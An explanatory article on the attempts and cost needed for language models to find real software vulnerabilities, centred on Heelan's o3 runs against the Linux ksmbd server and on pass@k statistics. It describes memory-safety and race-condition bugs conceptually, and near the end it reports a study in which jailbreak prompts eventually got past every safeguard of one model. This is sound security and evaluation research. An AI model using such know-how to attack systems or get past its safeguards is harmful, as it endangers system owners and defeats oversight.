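# How many attempts and how much compute language models need to find real bugs in large codebases

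## What does finding a real bug involve?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files, crashing a server or taking over a machine. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a customer can see a stranger's invoice by changing the order number in the address bar. Each vulnerability that becomes public normally gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,244 CVEs for 2025.

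Researchers and AI companies now search for such flaws with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model source code and ask it to find a security bug. Because each answer depends partly on chance, the same model may report a real bug on one try and miss it on the next, even when the code and the question are the same. A search can therefore take hundreds or thousands of tries, each of which costs money. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will usually fail the first ten. The strength of an inability argument, a claim that a model cannot find bugs of this kind, therefore depends on how many tries have failed and what further tries would cost.

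### The basic terms

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about when it is found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years before a model made by their company, Anthropic, found it. Once a vulnerability is public, it becomes an N-day. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that N-days still do much of the real damage, on machines whose owners have not installed the fix.

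Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety bugs. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer reserves a block of memory (a buffer), uses it and releases it, and the language does little to prevent mistakes. Bajaj and colleagues found a simple case in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. According to the programmer's comment, the code should reuse an existing buffer if it is large enough. But the size comparison was reversed, so the code reused buffers that were too small and wrote past their end. Apple shipped the error in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

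A use-after-free is a memory-safety bug in which a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it. By then the block may hold other data, possibly chosen by an attacker. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found one in the Firefox browser after twenty minutes.

The older automatic way to find such bugs is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. For FFmpeg, a video-processing library, the inputs are millions of randomly generated video files. Fuzzing misses some bugs. Bajaj and colleagues describe one in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that Google's fuzzer missed for over four years despite running continuously. The bug appears only when two threads of the program reach different parts of the networking code at almost the same moment,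 and until then nothing indicates that the fuzzer is close. An AI agent (a model that works with tools over many steps) helped by identifying the related functions and directing the fuzzer towards them.

Language models read text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code, or about 27,000 tokens, which is eight tokens a line. At that rate, the kernel's 30 million lines of C would come to about 240 million tokens, far more than fits in any model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that even on ordinary company code, a coding agent fills its window after covering a small part of the codebase, and then loses information as it compresses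 what it has read.

A run, or attempt, is one independent try by a model, from prompt to final report. The scaffold is the software around the model that selects code, supplies tools, starts runs and collects reports. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one. It starts an isolated container that holds the program and its source code, and gives the model a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads code, guesses at a flaw and tests the guess by running the program. The run ends with a bug report or a statement that no bug exists. The scaffold points each run at a different file so that hundreds of runs do not all return the same bug. A campaign is all the runs on one codebase, including those that found nothing.

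### Four steps and an invented bug

Finding a bug takes four steps: choosing where to look, recognising the flaw, confirming it and judging whether it matters. Bajaj and colleagues describe five phases in much the same order, but they split the choice of where to look into two and add reporting and patching at the end.

Suppose a theatre sells tickets through a server program written in C, with 40,000 lines in 200 files. When a customer books, the server stores a record of the booking in memory. When the customer cancels, the server frees that memory. A separate routine sends a reminder an hour before the show, and it still holds the address of the record after a cancellation. If the reminder then goes out, the program reads memory it has already freed, which is a bug called a use-after-free.

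A model first has to find the right part of the code, a task called localisation. Most of the 200 files hold page layouts, prices or translations, and perhaps fifteen handle anything a stranger can send. The scaffold of Carlini and colleagues asks the model to rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. Runs start with the highest-rated files. The theatre's booking file would get a high rating, but the reminder file might get a low one because it takes nothing from the internet, even though the bug depends on both files.

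Recognising the flaw means noticing that two pieces of code, each reasonable on its own, are unsafe together. The cancel function frees memory it has finished with, and the reminder function reads the record at the address it holds. A model that reads only one of these functions has no evidence of a bug. Even if it reads both, it may miss the connection when it is also reading thirty other functions. If it does connect them, it still has only an unconfirmed hypothesis at this point.

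To confirm the suspicion, the model writes a short test that books a ticket, cancels it and moves the clock forward to the reminder. It runs the server under AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Such a tool serves as an oracle, an automatic check of whether a claimed success is real. If the cancel function also removes the reminder from the list, through a helper in a file the model never opened, the test runs without errors and the suspicion was a false positive. Not every kind of bug has such a check. The web shop that shows strangers' invoices never crashes, so confirming that flaw requires someone who knows which invoices each user is allowed to see.

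Whether the theatre's bug matters depends on who can trigger it and what they gain. It is serious if any customer can trigger it and then control what the freed memory holds, but it hardly matters if every theatre runs the program with reminders switched off. Anthropic's work on Firefox shows that a bug can be real without being serious. The team sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and according to Carlini and colleagues every one was a true positive. The collaboration yielded 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity.

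Models can do this last step badly. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Echo, a security company, ran three models over the same three open-source projects. The models rated 55 of 121 findings as high or critical, and testing confirmed 31 of those as high. One model rated one issue critical, another rated it high and the third took it for documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low. Carlini and colleagues report much better judgement from Claude Mythos Preview. Human reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Filtering may explain part of the difference, since their scaffold ends with a second agent that discards minor findings.

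OpenAI followed the same steps on the Linux kernel in October 2026, using an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7 per cent of the total. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Triage agents then tried to trigger each one on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724, about three quarters. Further agents tested what the most promising bugs would allow, and OpenAI ended with 948 distinct vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

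### Puzzles and real code

Many tests of models' security skills use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which come from hacking competitions and training. The solver has to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Capture the Flags* (2026) gives a small example, Dynastic, in which the solver gets an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and has to work out how to decrypt the message to find the flag. An automatic check accepts only the correct flag.

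CTF tasks are designed to have a solution, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) removed some unsolvable ones from a set of 100 before testing models on it. When a run ends without a flag, then, the model has missed a solution that existed. *AgentLSD* (2026) notes that having a flag to check makes scoring simpler than in open-ended security work, where success may depend on judgement or on partial findings.

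The tasks are also small. A typical one has a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, according to *Cybench* (2024), a widely used collection, so there is little to search through. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the best models solved nearly all the medium to hard tasks. These results are good evidence that models can recognise and exploit a flaw, but much weaker evidence that they can find one in a codebase of a million lines.

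A flag proves that the model recovered the answer but doesn't show how, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that nobody then checks the path it took. OpenAI had the same problem with real code. In an early run, its agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them relied on a different bug from the one the agent was supposed to be testing.

Real code may not contain a bug. If a model reads the theatre's booking file and reports nothing, the report doesn't show whether the file is clean or the model missed a flaw. In 66 of 100 runs, o3 reported no bug in the code Heelan gave it. He could tell that these reports were wrong only because he already knew of a bug in that code.

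One model's failure to find a bug is also weak evidence that another model will miss it. Of the 121 findings in Echo's study, 100 came from only one of the three models, and one came from all three. Echo calls these findings "potential issues", so some may not be real bugs, and some of the difference between models may be random variation between runs. But Cloudflare also found that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target, and *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test built on published CVEs, found that dividing a fixed number of passes among several models found more bugs than giving them all to one.

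### Old bugs and new ones

Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by testing a model on bugs that people have already found. *HoF-Bench*, for example, gives the model the files that contain a published vulnerability and credits it only for identifying that exact flaw, not for naming just the right file or type of bug. Because the answer is known, an evaluator can repeat the run and calculate a hit rate, the share of runs on the same code that correctly report a given real bug.

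Public examples of vulnerabilities are likely to be in a model's training data, and *OpenAnt* (2026) argues that a high score on them may reflect memory more than analysis. Something similar happened when Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to build on known Linux vulnerabilities. In a few cases, it referred to walkthroughs that others had published. *JavaVulBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by sorting the test bugs by date and treating only those published after the model's training data ends as clean.

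Ben Asher and colleagues ran into this problem with Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the browser's past CVEs, but the team did not know how far to trust the result, so they asked it to find unreported bugs in the current version. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that if nobody knew of a bug, its description cannot have been in the training data, so the discovery must be genuine. That seems right about the particular bug. The model may still have seen similar ones, though human bug hunters also rely on the kinds of flaw they already know.

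A model's success rate is harder to measure on zero-days (previously unknown bugs) than on known bugs, because nobody knows how many bugs a large codebase contains. A search that finds three might have found all of them or only one in twenty. Once a new bug has been found, researchers can measure how often the model finds it by running the model many times on the unpatched code. Tests on known bugs give an exact success rate, but it is doubtful what that rate means, whereas zero-day discoveries are hard to dismiss even without one.

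### What a bug costs

People quote three different sums as the cost of finding a bug. Suppose the theatre pays for 500 runs at $10 each, run 312 finds the reminder bug, and other runs find four more bugs that testing confirms. Run 312 cost $10, the whole campaign cost $5,000, and the average cost per confirmed bug was $1,000 ($5,000 divided by five).

In the OpenBSD search, the run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, while the campaign's thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the bug. The campaign also produced "several dozen" other findings. If there were forty and all of them were valid, each cost roughly $500.

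The cost per confirmed bug depends on what counts as a bug. *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of OpenAI's Linux run at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities that gave full control. Counting all 1,724 bugs that the agents could reproduce, the cost is about $700 each. Even $700 is too high for discovery alone, because the total also includes writing exploits. But the total covers only model use, not the time of OpenAI's security researchers, who review every exploit, patch and severity rating before a report goes to the kernel's maintainers.

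## What did o3 find in the Linux kernel's SMB server?

On 22 May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 model found one known bug in the Linux kernel. It also turned up a second bug that nobody had reported. Heelan sent o3 a prompt containing source code, saved the answer and repeated this 100 times. The model had no tools, so it could not look up other parts of the kernel, compile the code or run a test.

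The code came from ksmbd, a server in the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using version 3 of the SMB (Server Message Block) protocol. The older Samba server runs as an ordinary program, but ksmbd runs inside the kernel, so a memory error in ksmbd is a kernel error that a stranger may be able to trigger over the network. The server is fairly small. *slice*, noperator's later test on the same code, counted 58 files with 26,400 lines, or about 204,000 tokens.

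Heelan had found several bugs in ksmbd while auditing it by hand. When OpenAI released o3, he used one of them to benchmark the model.

### The known bug

The benchmark bug, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, a system in which a central server confirms each user's identity. When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session and stores in it the address of a record about the user. If the client sends another login request for a session that is already valid, ksmbd frees the old user record and calls a function that should supply a new one but can return without doing so. The session then still holds the address of the freed record, which the login code reads.

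To find this bug, a reader has to work out three things:

- how a client can get a session into the valid state before the second login request;
- that some paths through the second function leave the old address in place;
- that other code may use the address afterwards.

Heelan says the bug is neither trivial nor "insanely complicated", and that he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes. Understanding it requires little knowledge of the rest of the kernel. Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the bug's severity as 7.8 out of 10 (high) and says it affects kernels from version 5.15 onwards.

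### What Heelan gave the model

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automatic bug-finding system, so he needed a rule that such a system could follow to choose code. He wrote that giving the model all of ksmbd was impractical because context windows were limited and models did worse as the input grew. His rule was to take one command handler at a time, meaning the function that deals with one type of request, such as logging in, writing to a file or logging off.

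For the benchmark he took the login handler and the functions it calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of three calls. He added the code that reads a request from the network, chooses a handler and closes the connection afterwards. He thought that without this code o3 would have to guess how the data had been set up and would report more false positives. The input mentioned above, about 3,300 lines and 27,000 tokens, consisted of all this code and was roughly an eighth of ksmbd.

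A program could apply this rule, but Heelan used his knowledge of the bug to choose the inputs. He chose the handler that contained the bug, and a depth of three because that was needed to include all the relevant code. He estimated that the ksmbd functions on the path to the bug total about 3,300 lines, so a person tracing the bug would have read almost all of the input anyway. An automatic system would have had to run the same search on every other handler and read the false reports from each.

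The prompt also narrowed the task to use-after-free bugs and described what ksmbd does, how its parts fit together and what an attacker might be able to do (its threat model). It didn't identify the vulnerable function or indicate that a bug was present. The benchmark is therefore close to a pointed test, in which the model gets the file or function known to contain a bug, although o3 still had to find the flaw among several thousand lines of code.

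Heelan also told the model that he would rather have no report than a false one. He had not tested whether this instruction helped. It may have caused the model to miss some bugs, since a model told to report nothing when in doubt may leave out a real bug. The hit rates below therefore depend on this prompt as well as on the models.

### Eight hits in a hundred runs

o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not find it at all. For o3, Heelan also reports 66 runs that concluded there was no bug and 28 false positives. With the 8 hits, that makes 102. He doesn't explain the extra two. He counts runs in one case and reports in the other, so perhaps two runs contained more than one report, or one of the numbers may be a slip.

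| Model | Code in the prompt | Hits on the Kerberos bug | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Login handler, about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Login handler | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Login handler | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| o3 | All handlers, about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

The intervals in the table come from a standard calculation on the counts and show how much luck could have affected them. o3's 8 hits in 100 runs fit any true hit rate between 3.5 and 15 per cent reasonably well. At 3.5 per cent, 8 or more hits would happen only about one time in forty, and at 15 per cent, 8 or fewer would be about as rare. A search would need about four times as many runs at the lower rate as at the higher one.

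Heelan read the result as a two- to threefold improvement of o3 over Sonnet 3.7, but the counts are too small to establish that. o3 had eight hits and Sonnet 3.7 had three, and a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five if the two models were equally good. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5, which had no hits, is much harder to attribute to chance, because two equally good models would split eight to zero less than one time in a hundred.

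Heelan noticed that o3's reports were short and to the point, like a bug report written by a person, while Sonnet 3.7's read like a work log. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a reader guessed that he had run Sonnet 3.7 without its thinking mode, which lets the model reason before it writes its answer. It is unclear from Heelan's post whether he did. If he did, Sonnet 3.7's three hits understate what it could do.

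### All the handlers at once

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 all the command handlers, which are in one file of about 9,000 lines, along with the code for opening and closing connections and choosing a handler. This input had about 12,000 lines and 100,000 tokens, nearly four times as many tokens per run as before. If o3 could still find bugs in it, an automatic system could give the model whole files instead of one handler at a time. He again ran the prompt 100 times.

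This time o3 found the Kerberos bug once. The drop from eight hits to one is probably real, although the two intervals overlap. If the longer input had made no difference, a gap this large would happen only three or four times in a hundred. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because a single hit is consistent with a true rate as low as 0.1 per cent or as high as 5 per cent.

Length may not be the only cause. The longer input contained at least one other real bug of the same type, and the benchmark would count a run that reported only that bug as a miss. Heelan learned of this second bug, in the handler for logging off, only when he read the output of the other runs. It is now CVE-2025-37899. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the kernel's fix and is dated 20 May 2025, two days before his post.

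At least one of the 100 runs found the new bug, but Heelan does not say how many did. Simon Willison's weblog says that o3 found it in 1 of the 100 runs, although Heelan's post gives that count for the Kerberos bug.

Even an exact count would probably overstate how easily o3 finds bugs like this one, because Heelan could only count hits on a new bug after some run had reported it. If the same code held ten other bugs, and each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each of them, 100 runs would most likely have missed most of them, and Heelan would not have known to include the missed bugs in an average.

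He estimated that o3 produced about one useful report for every fifty useless ones. He doesn't explain how he got this ratio. He may have counted one run out of 100 for each of the two bugs, but that is a guess. When o3 was given only the login handler, it produced 28 false positives and 8 correct reports, or 3.5 false positives for each correct one. The extra code therefore seems to have made the reports much more work to read through, even though it also led to the discovery.

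### A bug between two connections

The logoff bug is harder to see than the Kerberos bug because it involves two pieces of code that each work correctly when run alone. SMB 3.0 and later versions let a client attach a second network connection to an existing session. The kernel may then handle requests from the two connections in separate threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time.

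Suppose a customer of the theatre in the earlier example is logged in on a phone and a laptop that share one session. While the server is using the customer's record to process a booking from the laptop, the phone sends a request to log out. The server waits for the phone's own requests to finish, but not the laptop's, before it frees the customer's record and erases its address from the session. If the thread handling the booking then reads the record, it reads freed memory.

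ksmbd made the same mistake. The logoff handler waited for requests on its own connection but not for those on other connections attached to the session. The kernel kept a count of how many threads were using the session, which stopped it from freeing the session too early, but it kept no such count for the user record inside it.

The bug is hard to spot from the logoff handler alone, because the handler waits before it frees the record and then erases the address. To find the bug, a reader has to know that a second connection can share the session, notice that the wait does not cover that connection, and work out the order of events across two threads that triggers the bug. No single chain of function calls connects the code that frees the memory to the code that later uses it. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding this kind of bug before.

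Later measurements also suggest that timing bugs are hard for models. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce publicly known kernel bugs. One model reproduced 20.8 per cent of the bugs that depended on a race between threads and 55.3 per cent of the others. Reproducing a known bug differs from finding a new one, but both require the model to work out which order of events causes the failure.

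Heelan also learned from o3's report that his own fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. He had proposed erasing the address straight after freeing the record, but the logoff handler already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record between the two steps. He had exploited the sharing of sessions for an earlier ksmbd bug but had not thought of it this time. OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) describes the same gap in the Kerberos code, which needed a second fix.

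Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some contained the same inadequate fix as his, while others described how a second connection made that fix insufficient. He wrote that, in theory, he would have done a better job with o3 than without it. But he doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to notice the problem with his fix, given how many reports were wrong.

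### How far the result reaches

One confirmed discovery is enough to show that a general-purpose model of early 2025, with no tools and no special training for the task, could find a subtle and previously unknown bug in kernel code. The hit rates are much weaker evidence about anything beyond this test, because they describe one bug in one part of the kernel. A hundred more runs would give a more precise hit rate for the Kerberos bug but wouldn't help predict the rate for the next bug, which might be ten times easier or harder to find. Heelan planned a later post on o3's results across all the ksmbd bugs he had found, which would have been a better guide to how much hit rates vary between bugs.

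The process also relied on Heelan's expertise. He chose a part of the kernel he knew well, decided which functions o3 would see, and read the answers himself. His experience matters most for the logoff bug. He already knew that two connections could share a session, and a reader without that knowledge might have discarded the one useful report among dozens of poor ones. He had no oracle to sort the reports, though a commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that the kernel's own memory-error detector could serve as one if an agent were allowed to run the server.

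Anyone who repeats the experiment may get slightly different numbers even with the same model. Heelan deleted the file with the code for the first test and recreated it before publishing. He believed the new file was effectively identical but did not repeat the 100 runs with it.

### Later tests on ksmbd

Three months later, in August 2025, noperator ran the closest thing to a repeat, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. noperator searched all of ksmbd for the Kerberos bug, without choosing a handler first, and found it in all ten attempts. Each attempt cost $3.35 on average, and the first took about seven minutes.

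A conventional tool did much of the searching. CodeQL is a program that searches source code for patterns without running it. Its built-in queries for use-after-free bugs found nothing here, so noperator wrote a much looser one that listed every place where the code seemed to free an object and use it later. The search then went through these steps:

1. The query returned 1,722 possible bugs.
2. A filter kept only those in which the two functions were linked by at most three calls, which left 217.
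3. GPT-5 mini checked whether the code could really reach the later use, and whether both places referred to the same object. In the first attempt, nine candidates passed.
4. GPT-5 examined these nine more closely and kept one, the Kerberos bug.

One of the ten attempts also returned a second possible bug, which noperator had not checked. So the pipeline gave the right answer in all ten attempts with at most one false report, compared with 28 false reports in Heelan's 100 runs.

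Ten hits in ten attempts imply a success rate between 69 and 100 per cent, far above o3's 8 per cent. The newer model does not account for all of that difference, because the pipeline also narrowed the task. GPT-5 mini received an average of about 1,800 tokens per candidate, compared with o3's 27,000, and was told where the memory was freed and where it was used. The models therefore had to judge a specific suspicion without having to come up with one. Each attempt also involved more than 200 model calls, so it took much more work than one of Heelan's runs. Results for o3 in the same pipeline would show how much the filtering contributed, but nobody has published any.

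noperator's aim was to work without prior knowledge of the codebase, but the test did use knowledge of the bug. The pipeline searched only for use-after-free bugs, kept Heelan's depth of three calls, and relied on a query that noperator had checked against the known answer. It would probably not have found the logoff bug. There the two handlers run in different threads and neither calls the other, so a filter that looks for a chain of calls between them would be likely to throw the pair away.

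Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark with a 2026 model. A repeat would now have the training-data problem described earlier, because the answer is public. *VulInstruct* (2025), for example, prints the fix for the Kerberos bug as a worked example for language models. Researchers who retested discoveries in 2026 used other bugs, such as those from Anthropic's published examples that The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes.

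*Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* (Manizada, 2026) describes a team of agents that found two more bugs in ksmbd, CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433. Both are overflows in which the server writes past the end of the memory reserved for its reply. A modified version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small open model, found them after a couple of days of repeated passes over ksmbd, with a separate check on its findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster in the same scaffold. Manizada doesn't report the number of runs, so the hit rate can't be compared with Heelan's.

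Manizada calls the two bugs boring and says that finding them took only focused expert attention. Heelan's hundred runs over all the handlers were unlikely to report them, even if they were already in the code, because he had asked only for use-after-free bugs. A "no bug" result in his experiment was evidence about that type of flaw at most.

Heelan's later work covered other programs and used agents with tools. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a January 2026 post, he mentions that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He gives no hit rate for that discovery either, and no new figures for ksmbd. By then he thought that anyone searching for vulnerabilities could get more results by using more tokens, and he cited OpenAI's statement that its bug-finding agent, Aardvark,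 found more and better bugs as it used more tokens.

He also complained that nobody had a clear idea of what current models could do, because evaluators relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, artificial code and old bugs. He asked AI companies and government institutes to run their agents against hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many working attacks resulted. He wrote that a result of zero would also be worth publishing, as long as the number of tokens was very large.

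## How many attempts does a low hit rate require?

Suppose that o3's true hit rate on the Kerberos bug was the 8 per cent that Heelan measured. A single run then misses the bug with probability 0.92. Two runs both miss it with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, and ten runs all miss it with probability 0.92^10, or about 0.43. Ten runs would therefore find the bug at least once 57 per cent of the time. In general, if each run finds a bug with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is

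1 − (1 − p)^n

A 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, where p is the chance of a hit on each run and ln is the natural logarithm. This formula comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n runs miss, equal to 0.05 and solving for n.

| Hit rate per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Chance of a hit in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
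| 8% | 9 | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 9.5% |

When the hit rate p is low, a 95 per cent chance of finding the bug at least once takes about 3/p runs. The exact number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A bug with a tenth of the hit rate therefore takes about ten times as many runs. At $10 a run, the 36 runs needed at a hit rate of 8 per cent cost $360, and the 2,995 needed at 0.1 per cent cost almost $30,000.

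If each run has probability p of finding a bug, the first hit takes 1/p runs on average, or 100 runs at a 1 per cent hit rate. A search that stops after 100 runs will still miss such a bug 37 per cent of the time. Heelan's 8 hits are consistent with a true hit rate between 3.5 and 15 per cent, so a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit could require from 19 to 85 runs.

### What zero hits rule out

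The same equation gives an upper limit on the hit rate when every run has failed. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the chance that 100 runs all miss is slightly less than 5 per cent. That chance rises to 37 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. A hundred failures are therefore good evidence against a rate above 3 per cent, but almost no evidence against one of 0.1 per cent.

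To get the general bound, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 again and solve for p this time. The result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n once n is more than a few dozen. Ten failed runs leave room for a hit rate of up to 26 per cent, a hundred for 3 per cent and a thousand for 0.3 per cent. (The last section gave 3.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5's hundred failures because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 per cent for bad luck, where this bound leaves 5.)

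The bound is the highest hit rate at which n attempts would still have a 5 per cent chance of all failing. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely high and low rates seemed before the test. The bound applies only to the bug, model and prompt tested.

### Estimating the chance from a sample

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. A problem counted as solved if any of the k programs passed its tests. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of 164 problems with one try each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred.

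Measuring pass@10 by making ten attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeeds gives only a yes or a no per problem, so the result depends heavily on luck. Another way is to make many attempts and use the share that succeed as p in the formula above. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased, meaning that its average would be wrong even over many repetitions.

For example, suppose the true hit rate is 50 per cent, so that pass@2 is 75 per cent, and an evaluator makes two runs. A quarter of the time neither run succeeds, and the formula gives 0. Half the time one run succeeds, and the formula gives 75 per cent. A quarter of the time both succeed, and it gives 100 per cent. The average is 62.5 per cent, which is below the true 75 per cent.

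Chen and colleagues avoid the bias by counting groups of runs. Suppose that an evaluator makes n runs and c of them succeed. The estimator is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. In the two-run example, the only group of two is both runs, so it contains a success whenever either run succeeds. The estimator gives 0, 100 and 100 per cent in the three cases, and the average, weighted by the probability of each case, is the correct 75 per cent.

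For o3's 8 hits in 100 runs, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 58 per cent and the simple formula gives 57 per cent, so the correction makes little difference. It matters more when k is large compared with n. With one hit in ten runs, for example, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 50 per cent and the simple formula gives 41 per cent. The estimator does not work when k is larger than n, so we cannot use it to estimate pass@1,000 directly from 100 runs.

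### When bugs differ in difficulty

Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, which Codex solved in 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent of attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct solution, the easiest needs two attempts, the middle one 17 and the hardest 598. The average hit rate of 36 per cent would give a figure of seven attempts, which is too few for the two harder problems.

The same error can make a search of a whole codebase look far more thorough than it was. Suppose half of the bugs in a program have a hit rate of 10 per cent and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, and putting that into the formula gives an expectation that 100 runs will find 99 per cent of the bugs. The runs will actually find nearly all of the easy half but only 9.5 per cent of the hard half, or about 55 per cent of the total. Finding 95 per cent of the bugs takes about 2,300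 runs, compared with the 58 calculated from the average rate.

Using the average hit rate to predict how many bugs many runs will find always gives an overestimate, because extra hits on an easy bug raise the average without finding anything new. The correct method is to calculate the chance of finding each bug in that number of runs, then average those chances.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 tries per problem in mathematics and programming. On one set of programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one try and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If every problem had had a 0.02 per cent hit rate, 10,000 tries would have solved 86 per cent. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9 per cent of a set of real software bugs with one try and 56 per cent with 250. At a uniform hit rate of 15.9 per cent, 250 tries would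 have repaired practically all of them.

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the share of problems solved often changes fairly smoothly, as a power of the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because the chance of failing a single problem on every try shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try and k is the number of tries.

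"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" attributes the power law to a few very hard problems, which dominate the average once the model has solved the easy ones. The paper proves that if the number of problems with a hit rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p close to zero, the share still unsolved after k tries eventually falls as k^(−b). If b is 1, ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If b is 0.3, they leave about half as many. The paper tests this explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts that attackers used to get past models' safeguards. For one model in the second set, Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law, because every prompt eventually worked and none were very hard.

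Researchers can use such a curve to forecast the results of a long search from a short one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, forecasts poorly. The fitted points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent. A short search also mostly shows how fast the easy problems get solved, while the later part of the curve depends on the hard ones.

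Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how hit rates vary across problems by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible type of curve, and calculate pass@k from that estimate. They also spend more of the tries on problems the model has rarely or never solved. Their forecasts were closer than the older ones to the results of 10,000 real tries per problem.

These studies used mathematics, programming and safeguard attacks, so the exact curves may not carry over to security bugs. The argument about unequal difficulty should still apply, because it requires only that some bugs are much harder to find than others. Forecasting is harder for bugs because nobody has a list of the undiscovered bugs in a real program, whereas Kazdan and colleagues knew how many problems they had, including the ones the model never solved.

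### New bugs as new species

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a similar problem in biology. A zoologist on an island sees one animal at a time, doesn't know how many species exist or how common each one is, and wants to know the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. The paper gives error bounds for this estimate.

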